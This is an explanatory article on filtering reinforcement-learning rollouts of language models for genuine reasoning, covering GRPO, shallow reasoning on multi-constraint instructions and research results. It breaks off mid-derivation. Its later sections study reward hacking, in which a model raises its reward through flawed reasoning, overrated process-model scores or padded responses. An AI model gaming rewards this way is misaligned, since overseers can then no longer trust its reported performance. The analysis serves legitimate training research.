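# Filtering training rollouts for genuine reasoning in reinforcement learning of language models

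## What does it mean to filter rollouts for reasoning?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers strengthen this reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt, including both the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. A rollout filter is a rule for choosing which rollouts, or whole sets of rollouts, may influence the adjustment.

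The simplest filters judge a rollout only by its answer. Newer ones also consider the reasoning, since a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning or from almost none. Answering with almost no reasoning is common when an instruction has many requirements. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* that ordinary chat models, when told to reason about such an instruction first, mostly paraphrase it and then answer. Reasoning is shallow when it restates or pads the task without working out what the answer requires.

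Most experiments with these filters use openly available models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or instruction following. Whether the results hold for much larger models is an open question.

### One training step

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the procedure using the example of a model that attempts the same mathematics problem eight times. The repeated attempts measure the model's remaining uncertainty about that problem.

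The step begins when the trainer picks a prompt and has the model write a group of responses to it, with enough randomness that they differ. Group size depends on budget and convention. Qin and colleagues drew 8 responses per prompt, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew 4 in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, used 64.

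Next, a verifier, which is a program or judge model, checks each answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with the known one; for a coding task, it can run tests. Instructions with many requirements need a mixture of methods. Qin and colleagues used short Python programs to check keywords, word counts and formats, and a second language model to give a true-or-false verdict on qualities such as tone and theme.

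The trainer then turns the verdict into a number, the reward. In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and a reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. Some schemes use a finer scale. Qin and colleagues gave +2 to an answer that met every requirement that applied, −2 to one that met none, and a score in between for partial success. They also added or subtracted a point depending on whether the reasoning and answer were laid out correctly.

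A reward by itself does not tell the optimiser much, because 1 out of 1 means little on an easy problem and a great deal on a hard one. So the trainer converts rewards into advantages. The advantage of a rollout is a signed weight that says how strongly the update should make it more or less likely. The usual recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For rollout *i* with reward $R_i$,

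$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. With 4 of 8 rollouts correct and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each incorrect one. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, that one gets about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each. A rare success therefore counts for more.

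Proximal policy optimization, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, GRPO therefore judges a response only against other responses to the same prompt, which is why trainers who use it often sample many more responses per prompt than users of other methods do. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that they would make up 44% of groups of eight for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

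In the last step, the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of each rollout becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Training usually also includes clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of the model. The trainer then samples rollouts for the next prompts from the updated model and repeats the process.

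Each rollout has one advantage, which the optimiser applies to every token. With an outcome reward, a sentence that works something out therefore gets the same advantage as a sentence of padding in the same rollout.

### Rewarding, filtering, imitating

There are three ways to make the quality of the reasoning count, and papers often combine them.

A trainer can reward the reasoning directly by using a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a chain of thought. In the version described in *DeepSeekMath*, the PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group, and the trainer normalises the scores by their mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of a response can receive different advantages. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this did better than rewarding the answer alone.

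The objection is that training a model to maximise a fallible score can raise the score without improving the reasoning, a failure known as reward hacking. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, point out that developers usually train a process reward model (PRM) in advance, on a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning the language model's writing changes, and on hard problems it produces text unlike anything in that set. The PRM misjudges this text, and the optimiser pushes the language model towards whatever the PRM overrates.

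Filtering uses the same kind of information more cautiously. The verifier's result remains the reward, and the judgement about reasoning only determines which rollouts are used in the update. In the method of Ye and colleagues, the trainer samples more rollouts than the update needs, ranks the correct ones by PRM score, and drops the lowest-ranked. One variant also drops incorrect rollouts whose steps score well. If the PRM scores a rollout wrongly, the update loses a good example or includes a poor one, but no rollout gets extra reward because its PRM score was too high.

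This makes training safer, but only to a limited extent, because the update can still reinforce whatever style of reasoning passes the filter. The pressure to pass the filter is weaker than it would be under a direct reward, but it remains. Removing some rollouts can also change the advantages of those that stay, because GRPO scores each rollout against its group.

Behaviour cloning instead trains the model by imitation. The trainer takes responses written by an expert, typically a stronger model, and trains the smaller model to assign them higher probability, token by token. Qin and colleagues ran this alongside reinforcement learning, with expert reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a large open reasoning model. A filter can only choose among rollouts that the model already produces, but an expert response can supply a decent analysis even when none of the eight rollouts contains one.

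In the same experiments, however, imitation alone gave uneven results. Training only on expert responses raised the average score over seven instruction-following benchmarks from 50.61 to 59.67 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but lowered it from 68.58 to 59.85 for Ministral-8B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues attribute the weakness to poor generalisation beyond the kinds of text in the expert data.

### From right answers to good reasoning

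Filtering rollouts by whether the answer is correct is older than GRPO. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question in a large set. The researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model's rationales until performance levelled off. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. The method reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

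Zelikman and colleagues say this assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. That is plausible on average, but it doesn't show that any particular rationale is good, and the procedure never checks individual rationales. They also note that the filter amounts to a reward. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, and no group mean is subtracted, the incorrect answers contribute nothing to the update.

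Rejection sampling fine-tuning is similar to STaR. The trainer samples several responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, fine-tunes the current model on them, and repeats. STaR instead samples one response per question, restarts from the original model each round, and uses hints. Both methods discard wrong answers, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely.

Xiong and colleagues compared rejection sampling with GRPO on three mathematics benchmarks and found a small gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% before training, 52.3% after plain rejection sampling, 56.1% after rejection sampling with GRPO's clipping and a related correction, and 56.3% after GRPO itself. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the last two methods averaged 27.6% and 28.4%. In further tests, they traced most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler reinforcement-learning baseline to the removal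 of prompts with only wrong answers from the update, so in these experiments much of the benefit that people had credited to the formula came from choosing the data.

Later filters removed prompts that were too easy or too hard, discarded groups in which every rollout had the same outcome, or kept a balanced mix of right and wrong rollouts. All of these select by outcome. The methods from 2025 add a test of the reasoning itself. As described, Ye and colleagues' method relies on step scores. Qin and colleagues compare the model's answers after reasoning with its answers when the reasoning is left empty, and skip a prompt when the answers after reasoning compare poorly.

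### A running example

Mathematics problems force some working out, because the answer is hard to reach without it. Instructions often do not, and they make shallow reasoning easy to see. Take this one, with a text attached:

> If the text is in French, translate it and list three main points. Otherwise summarise it in exactly two sentences, in under 50 words, without the word "however".

The attached text is an English news report about a town that plans to close a bridge, so only the second half of the instruction applies. A constraint is active if it applies once the instruction's conditions are resolved. Three are active here: the answer must be two sentences long, stay under 50 words, and not use "however". The prompt also mentions a translation and a list of points, but an answer that includes them is wrong.

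A constraint structure is the way requirements combine. The commonly used names for these structures come from *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ComplexBench, a test of 1,150 instructions. In an And structure, the output must meet several constraints at once, such as the three constraints on the summary. A Chain is a series of tasks in order, where a later task may depend on the result of an earlier one; "translate it and list three main points" reads most naturally as a Chain. A Selection has several branches and a condition that picks one, so only the chosen branch determines the correct output. Here the condition is the language of the text.

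An instruction is Nested when one of these structures sits inside another. The example is Nested because its Selection has a Chain in one branch and an And in the other. Real users also write instructions like this. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with over a million daily users. The everyday ones were mostly simple in structure, while the professional ones also included Selection and nesting.

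Now consider two chains of thought, both invented for illustration. The first is shallow:

> The user wants me to handle the text according to its language, either translating it and listing the main points or writing a short summary. I should follow the instructions carefully and make sure that my answer is clear and accurate.

Nothing in it is false. But it never establishes which language the text is in, so it never selects a branch, and the word limit has shrunk to "short". The ban on "however" is gone altogether. The second does the work:

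> The text is in English, so the French branch doesn't apply and I don't need a translation or a list. I need exactly two sentences and fewer than 50 words. To contrast safety with lost trade, I can use "but" instead of "however". My draft is "The council will close the old bridge in March because inspectors found cracks in two piers. Shopkeepers object to the lost trade, but the council expects to reopen it by June." That is two sentences and 31 words.

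Each step here changes which answers are acceptable. But the model may well produce the same two-sentence summary after the first chain of thought, because writing short summaries of English news reports is a familiar task and many such summaries don't contain "however" anyway.

Suppose that in a group of eight, four answers pass, three of them after shallow reasoning like the first passage and one after reasoning like the second. With rewards of 1 and 0, all four passing rollouts have an advantage of +1. If the careful rollout's summary had run to 52 words, the whole rollout, including its sound analysis, would have had a negative advantage. The GRPO objective that Qin and colleagues use also averages over the tokens of each response, so tokens in shorter responses carry more weight. If a shallow rollout is 80 tokens long and the careful one 250, each token of the paraphrase gets about three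 times the weight of each token of the analysis.

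## Why do models reason shallowly about instructions with many constraints?

An outcome reward can let shallow reasoning survive, but chat models already reason this way before any such training. A simple comparison brings it out: give a model the same instruction twice, asking once for the answer alone and once for a chain of thought followed by the answer. In the experiments for *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin and colleagues did this on seven benchmarks of instruction following. They also tried a two-step version, in which the model first writes its thoughts and then receives the original request again, together with those thoughts, and answers. The average scores were:

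| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought, then answer | Two separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.61 | 38.81 | 45.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.58 | 68.28 | 71.18 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 68.58 | 57.47 | 64.14 |

All three models did worse when they reasoned first. The 7B model's average is a little misleading because over half of the loss comes from FB-Bench, which tests how models respond to human feedback. Its score there fell from 59.29 to 42.65, while it lost between 0.2 and 3.5 points on each of the other six benchmarks. The 1.5B model scored lower on every benchmark, including an 18-point drop on ComplexBench.

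The reasoning was also very short. On ComplexBench, the 7B model's answers averaged 419 tokens, but the reasoning before them averaged only 80. That is roughly sixty English words, which leaves little room to do more than restate a complicated instruction.

Some of the damage probably comes from formatting rather than reasoning. IFBench, a set of 58 newer constraints, has a strict score and a loose score that forgives minor deviations in formatting. When Ministral-8B reasoned before answering, the share of constraints it met fell from 17.31% to 14.92% on the strict score but rose from 24.47% to 31.34% on the loose one. These opposite changes on the same responses suggest that the problem was stray text around the answer more than a misunderstood request. Qin and colleagues also observed that chat models new to reasoning and answer tags often leave fragments of them in the final response.

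Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the same direction of effect in a broader comparison, *When Thinking Fails*. They tested 15 models on ComplexBench and on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with one to three simple constraints each, such as a word count or a required keyword. When prompted to reason, every model got worse on ComplexBench, and only Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct improved on IFEval. The size of the loss varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 85.2% to 84.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6% to 90.2%. All of these models were out by early 2025, and some of the strongest lost little, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

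The loss also depends on the set-up. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's IFEval score by almost 17 points in the tests by Qin and colleagues but by only about 4 in those by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to think specifically about the instruction's constraints and conditions. The scoring may have differed too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompt.

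### Habit and training

Qin and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned chat models to respond straight away. These models were trained on little general-purpose reasoning text, so when a prompt requires reasoning, they write a polite preamble and go straight to the answer. This explanation fits the 80 tokens well. It also fits the results with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Qin and colleagues allowed up to six turns, but the 7B model usually stopped at the second, accepting an answer that still broke constraints.

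If the habit of answering at once were the whole explanation, models trained to reason at length should be free of the problem. They aren't. Li and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended-thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base. In both pairs the reasoning version scored slightly lower on both benchmarks. (These pairs are not clean comparisons, since a reasoning model may have gone through other training as well.)

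In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to write an article about the sounds of a city at night. The article had to include "neon", "whisper" and "echo", run to exactly ten sentences, and have "light" or "lights" as the third word of the fourth sentence. In its reasoning, Qwen3-32B repeated these requirements and stated that the punctuation and sentence count needed checking, but drafted no sentences. After further training, the model tried "under the neon lights" for the fourth sentence, counted the words, found "neon" in third place, and rewrote the sentence to begin "Under neon lights".

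Wang and colleagues call the first pattern, in which a model restates the instruction without really checking for compliance, lazy reasoning. They consider it the main reason models fail at complex instructions. To replace it, they ran reinforcement learning on a small Qwen3 model until it began to plan sentences ahead and check its drafts. They then sampled responses from this model and, for some versions, from stronger commercial and open models. They kept about 2,000 responses that passed checks on correctness, reasoning and fluency, and fine-tuned the original model on them. Finally, they ran two more rounds of reinforcement learning, first on easy prompts and then on hard ones.

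The 32B model improved from 0.877 to 0.938 on IFEval and from 0.384 to 0.575 on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. A 1.7B version trained only on responses from its own model family rose from 0.747 to 0.882 on IFEval, which shows that a model that reasons shallowly can learn to check its work without a stronger teacher.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the checking, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded the model directly for meeting the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests. Wang and colleagues removed training stages and loss functions one at a time, but no comparison varied only whether the model planned and checked. Their claim about the main cause is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

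### Instructions that leave nothing to work out

Unlike mathematics problems, many instructions let a model answer without reasoning first. For example, a model asked for a short, cheerful product description in under 100 words can start writing immediately and often satisfy every constraint. Qin and colleagues describe this as the basic difference between the two kinds of task.

Their results partly support this. They gave the 7B model a human-made breakdown of each ComplexBench instruction into the relevant smaller instructions. On And instructions, where all constraints apply at once, the score fell from 85.85 to 84.27. On Selection instructions, where a condition decides which branch applies, it rose from 65.67 to 70.49. Analysis helps little when the requirements form a flat list, but more when some of them cancel others. The breakdown also gives away part of the solution by dropping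 the branches that don't apply, so the improvement is closer to an upper limit on what the model could gain by doing the analysis itself.

If mathematics requires step-by-step reasoning and instructions don't, training on mathematics might also improve reasoning about instructions. Qin and colleagues trained the 7B model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, and its average score with reasoning switched on rose from 68.28 to 72.12 across the seven instruction benchmarks. Training on complex instructions alone lowered the average to 64.81, even though that run had extra help from a filter and expert responses. Training on an equal mixture of the two raised it to 73.44.

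Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program can check, such as a required language, a length limit or a closing phrase. They trained each of four Qwen base models in four ways, using about 40,000 mathematics problems or a filtered subset of them. The share of MathIF responses that met every constraint fell in 15 of the 16 runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 15.95% to 10.48% under plain reinforcement learning, while the model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%.

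The two findings may be compatible. Qin and colleagues began with a model already tuned to follow instructions and tested it on instructions. Fu and colleagues began with models without that tuning, rewarded them for correct mathematical answers, and tested them on mathematics problems with constraints attached. One variant of the training also gave a small bonus for including the markers around the reasoning. Such training can teach a model to reason thoroughly about the mathematics while it still reasons shallowly about the attached constraints.

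### Losing sight of the constraints

A model may list every constraint in its reasoning and still miss some of them in its answer. Li and colleagues manually reviewed all 541 IFEval cases and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to find out why a chain of thought sometimes changed which constraints the answer met. Most cases fell into four patterns. Reasoning helped with format and structure, such as valid JSON or an output wrapped in double quotation marks, and with exact wording. In one case, a cover letter had to end with a set phrase and nothing after it. The model added a full stop when it answered directly but left it out after reasoning about the rule.

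In the first harmful pattern, the reasoning focused on content and the answer broke a simple mechanical rule, such as a word limit or a requirement to use only lower case. In the second, the answer included well-meant additions that the instruction had ruled out, such as an English explanation beside a text that had to be entirely in another language.

In one example of reported harm, the task was to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku met every constraint, but the response failed because the reasoning before it contained commas. Whether the ban covers the reasoning is debatable, but the failure doesn't reflect the quality of the answer. If the scoring treated many other cases the same way, part of the measured harm is an artefact of the scoring.

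To test whether reasoning distracts a model from the constraints, Li and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, in varying proportions, as it writes each new one. They had GPT-4o mark the parts of each prompt that state constraints. If $C$ is the set of those tokens and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the attention that layer $l$ of the network gives to token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the layer's attention heads, then the constraint attention is

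$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer and subtracted the value after reasoning from the value without it. The difference was positive in most cases, meaning the model usually attended less to the constraints after reasoning. The drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when it made it better, especially in the early and middle layers. The supporting plots come from two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

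Part of the drop occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so any attention to reasoning tokens leaves less for the prompt. Suppose ten constraint tokens each get 2% of the attention. If the model then writes a chain of thought that gets half of all attention, and the rest shrinks in proportion, each constraint token gets 1%. This would happen even if the model had copied every constraint into its reasoning and was attending to the copies, because the measure doesn't count them. The difference between cases where reasoning hurt and cases where it helped is therefore more informative, but it is a correlation and doesn't show whether the lower attention caused the failures.

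Li and colleagues then tried four remedies:

- Worked examples in the prompt had erratic effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct collapsed from 77.3% to 44.5%.
- A second pass, in which the model checked its answer against every constraint and revised it, helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval and hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide from the instruction whether to reason helped every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval it did nothing for three of the Llama models, and models in general chose to reason too often.
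- A separate classifier, trained for each model to predict when reasoning would pay, gave the most consistent gains over reasoning every time.

Even with the classifier, ten of the 13 models that Li and colleagues list scored lower on IFEval than they did without any reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.0% with reasoning, 69.7% with the classifier and 75.2% when answering directly. The classifier works largely by turning reasoning off, which avoids the harm but leaves the reasoning as shallow as before.

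The second pass makes the model do the checking that is missing from lazy reasoning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.3% on IFEval, compared with 57.7% with ordinary reasoning and 63.6% with none. The second pass failed on ComplexBench, and with the smallest models on both benchmarks, which suggests that telling a model to look for violations helps only if it can recognise them.

### Distance between the request and the answer

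A related explanation is that a long chain of thought puts so much text between the request and the answer that the constraints have less influence on the answer. Fu and colleagues sorted the MathIF responses of three models by reasoning length and found that compliance fell as length rose. This is weak evidence on its own, because models write more about hard problems, and Fu and colleagues also found that models follow constraints less often on harder problems.

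They therefore changed the length directly. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to finish reasoning, they appended the word "Wait", which made it continue. On the easiest problems, the share of constraints met declined steadily as they raised the number of repetitions from two to eight. In another experiment, they trained the same model with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint in 19.05% of cases, compared with 16.43% at 2,000, 16.91% at 4,000 and 14.29% at 8,000. Its average on mathematics rose from 28.73% at the shortest limit to 39.82% at the longest.

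If models miss constraints because they are too far from the answer, moving them closer should help. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 59.29% of cases, up from 43.81%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. They describe the drop as modest, which is fair for this model but not for the others. The 1.5B model rose from 17.14% to 21.66% on constraints and fell from 31.67% to 22.38% on correct solutions. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B fell from 51.90% to 30.00% on correct solutions, while the share of individual constraints it met barely changed, from 32.26% to 33.14%.

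The two-step method in the table at the start of this section also repeats the request before the model answers. On ComplexBench, the 7B model wrote about as much reasoning with this method (79 tokens against 80), but it scored 76.53 instead of 72.00 and beat the 74.47 it scored when answering directly. Since the amount of reasoning barely changed, the position of the request and the separation of the answer from the reasoning evidently matter. However, neither experiment isolates the effect of distance, because repeating a constraint also emphasises it, and a separate answering step also keeps stray reasoning out of the answer.

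Distance from the request can't explain why 80-token chains of thought are empty, because the request is only sixty words back. It better explains why long reasoning goes wrong.

### Long reasoning that never divides the task

Shallow reasoning can also be long. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, studied models that call outside functions, or tools, to look something up or carry out an action. The requests are often complex instructions in the sense used here, because one call may need the result of another, as in a Chain. The researchers sampled 20 rollouts per query from Qwen3-8B and sorted the thoughts in each into four types: breaking the task down, reflecting on possible errors, verifying results, and drawing inferences. In conversations with several turns, the model broke the task down very little and reflected a great deal. It balanced the two much better in single-turn tool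 tasks and in mathematics.

Xu and colleagues also use the term "lazy reasoning" for long, repetitive reasoning, which looks quite unlike Qwen3-32B's brief paraphrase. They identify it by thresholds on the number of tokens and reflections, so a rollout has to be fairly long to qualify. In one example, a user wants a travel budget equal to 50,000 RMB, but the function that sets budgets accepts only US dollars. Qwen3-8B correctly decides to convert the amount before setting the budget, doubts this, considers whether the user meant RMB after all, and reaches the same decision several more times. It then issues both calls at once, with a placeholder name where the dollar amount should be. After retraining, the model lists the two subtasks, calls the conversion function, receives 7,142.86 dollars, and sets the budget to that amount.

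They argue that the model falls back on trial and error when it has not divided the task into subtasks. To test this, they joined simple queries into longer ones, and accuracy fell as the number of subtasks grew. They also supplied a breakdown by hand and had the model follow it step by step, which raised accuracy on multi-turn tasks. This second result is stronger causal evidence than the attention measurements because it comes from changing the suspected cause. It also agrees with the gain on Selection instructions when the 7B model received a human-made breakdown.

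Models seem to have the ability to divide a task into subtasks but rarely use it. When asked to break tasks down, Qwen3-8B succeeded 73.8% of the time without a reference solution or examples, and 93.2% of the time with both. As a remedy, the model divides each training task with the help of the reference solution, solves the subtasks, and joins the pieces into one long response. Fine-tuning on 40,000 such responses teaches it to do the same unprompted.

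As a side effect, this fine-tuning made the model's rollouts so alike that almost all rewards in a group were equal, which left GRPO little to learn from. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced advantages close to zero with a small positive value that grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token, up to a cap. This encouraged varied reasoning and brought back some of the reflection that fine-tuning had suppressed.

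On the multi-turn part of a standard tool-use benchmark, the 8B model improved from 33.0% to 63.8%, while a comparison model trained with GRPO alone, without the fine-tuning on divided tasks, fell to 26.8%. The share of multi-turn errors that Xu and colleagues attribute to lazy reasoning dropped from 45% to 6%. Their definition of lazy reasoning counts reflections, which the fine-tuning directly reduces, so part of this drop would follow even if the reasoning had improved less. The accuracy scores don't depend on the definition, so they are better evidence of improvement.

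The same experiments also bear on whether longer reasoning helps. Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to queries that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in exactly 10 of 20 rollouts. In mathematics, right responses predominated within a range of longer, more reflective reasoning. In multi-turn tool use, right and wrong responses had nearly the same distribution of length and of reflections. For instruction following, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the length of a chain of thought and its benefit over answering directly, which ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across 13 models and two benchmarks.

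Wang and colleagues seem at first to contradict this, since they rewarded length on purpose and saw correctness rise along with it. For a response of $L$ tokens, with a maximum of $L_{max}$ and a correctness score $R_c$, they used

$$\gamma(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{max}}\right)$$

and added $2R_c\,\gamma(L)$ to the reward if $R_c$ was at least 0.2, subtracted $\gamma(L)$ if it was lower, and subtracted 2 if the response reached the maximum. At half the maximum length, $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a response with a correctness score of 1 gains 1 point and one with a score of 0.1 loses half a point. Length pays only in company with a good answer. With such a reward, length and correctness will tend to rise together in training whether or not one causes the other.

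The length of a model's reasoning therefore does not measure its depth, and neither does the number of times the model reconsiders. In the responses that Wang and colleagues selected for fine-tuning, "Wait" often introduces a check of a draft against a constraint, but in Qwen3-8B's reasoning about the travel budget, the model writes "Wait" and then goes over the same two function calls again.

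## Why can rewarding right answers leave reasoning unsound?

An outcome reward is no better than length as a measure of reasoning depth, because the verifier doesn't check the chain of thought. It can still improve reasoning indirectly if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. Researchers disagree about how large this indirect effect is.

### How reward can rise without better reasoning

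Ye and colleagues set out the problem in a short calculation. Suppose that a share $a$ of a model's attempts reason validly and the rest contain an error somewhere. A valid attempt always passes, and a flawed one passes with probability $e$. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, valid attempts contribute $a$ to the expected reward and flawed attempts contribute $e(1-a)$:

$$E[r] = a + e(1-a)$$

Training is supposed to raise $a$, the share of attempts with valid reasoning, but the reward also rises with $e$, the share of flawed attempts that pass. With $a = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, the expected reward is 0.55. It can rise to 0.65 if the model reasons validly in 61% of its attempts and $e$ stays the same, or if $a$ stays the same and 30% of flawed attempts pass. Ye and colleagues call the second case, where a model gains reward without reasoning better, outcome reward hacking.

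The formula assumes that valid reasoning always passes, which is not quite true. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting or notation. If valid attempts pass with probability $c$ instead of 1, the first term becomes $ca$ and the argument still holds.

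One of Ye and colleagues' training examples shows how a flawed attempt can pass a check of its final answer. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find the minimum number of weighings on a balance needed to identify the counterfeit. The response begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the balance would tilt even without a counterfeit, and the response's deductions from the tilt are unjustified. Its final answer, 2, is still correct.

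To see how common these flawed-correct responses are, Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude, a commercial language model, judge the correct ones. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them. In the notation above, this means that

$$\frac{e(1-a)}{a + e(1-a)} = 0.2628, \quad\text{so}\quad e \approx 0.36 \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If half of all attempts were valid, flawed attempts would have to pass about 36% of the time, which is not the small probability that Ye and colleagues have in mind. But the audit did not measure the share of attempts that were valid. If that share were 20%, the pass rate of flawed attempts, $e$, would be about 9%.

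The audit also defines a flaw broadly. Its prompt lists skipped steps and random guessing alongside logical and arithmetic errors, and a single unsupported step makes the whole solution flawed. The audit could therefore mark a terse but correct solution as flawed. Skipped steps are relevant to shallow reasoning, but the audit doesn't show that a quarter of the correct answers rested on a mistake. Ye and colleagues describe Claude's verdicts as approximate and no substitute for careful human judgement.

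### Lucky passes on instructions

Flawed attempts probably pass more often on instructions than on mathematics, since chat models often meet constraints without writing any reasoning at all.

Under the earlier instruction, the model must translate a French text and summarise any other text in two sentences. For an English text, a program can count the sentences and words and search for "however", but it can't detect whether the model checked the language. If nine in ten training texts are English, a model that always writes a two-sentence summary picks the right branch for 90% of the prompts. On the English prompts, rollouts earn the same reward whether or not their reasoning included that check. Only the French prompts can give a higher reward to rollouts that check the language, and only if at least one rollout in the group does so. If none does, they all fail and every advantage is zero.

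Developers do train models this way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open training recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters (12 billion active per token). One of its eight stages is reinforcement learning on instructions, in which the model earns a reward only if its response meets every requirement. The training set includes 14,000 single prompts with two to six constraints each, and a Python function checks each constraint. One prompt asks for three paragraphs of fewer than 40 words each, with "therefore" used exactly once in the whole answer. Another 13,000 prompts are conversations, in which a judge model checks any requirement that a program can't, such as respecting an allergy the user mentioned several turns earlier.

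Rewarding a response only when it meets every constraint makes lucky passes rarer. If a shallow response has an 80% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it meets two constraints 64% of the time but six only 26% of the time. The rule works less well when the constraints are easy or when responses that meet one tend to meet the others.

The stage raised the share of IFBench prompts on which the model met every constraint from 63.8% to 77.8%. It also raised the score on Multi-challenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. Chang and colleagues got larger gains when they started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They take this as a sign that a model has to reason about complex constraints before it answers. That is plausible, but the reward doesn't depend on such reasoning, and the benchmarks score only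 the final response. The gains therefore don't show whether the model considers the constraints more carefully than before.

A side experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how closely a model adapts to whatever earns the reward. When they added requirements for optional content, about ten per prompt, the model began writing long, redundant responses that covered as many of them as possible. With only the necessary requirements, its final responses became shorter over training.

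### The case that right answers teach right reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding right answers does encourage sound reasoning. They accept that flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, but they prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO still favours valid reasoning.

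The main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that valid reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce a right answer, so $c > e$. They also assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. The mean reward is then close to $\mu = ca + e(1-a)$. A valid attempt earns $c$ on average and a flawed one earns $e$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives their average advantages:

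$$\bar{A}_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-a)(c-e)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{a(c-e)}{\sigma}$$

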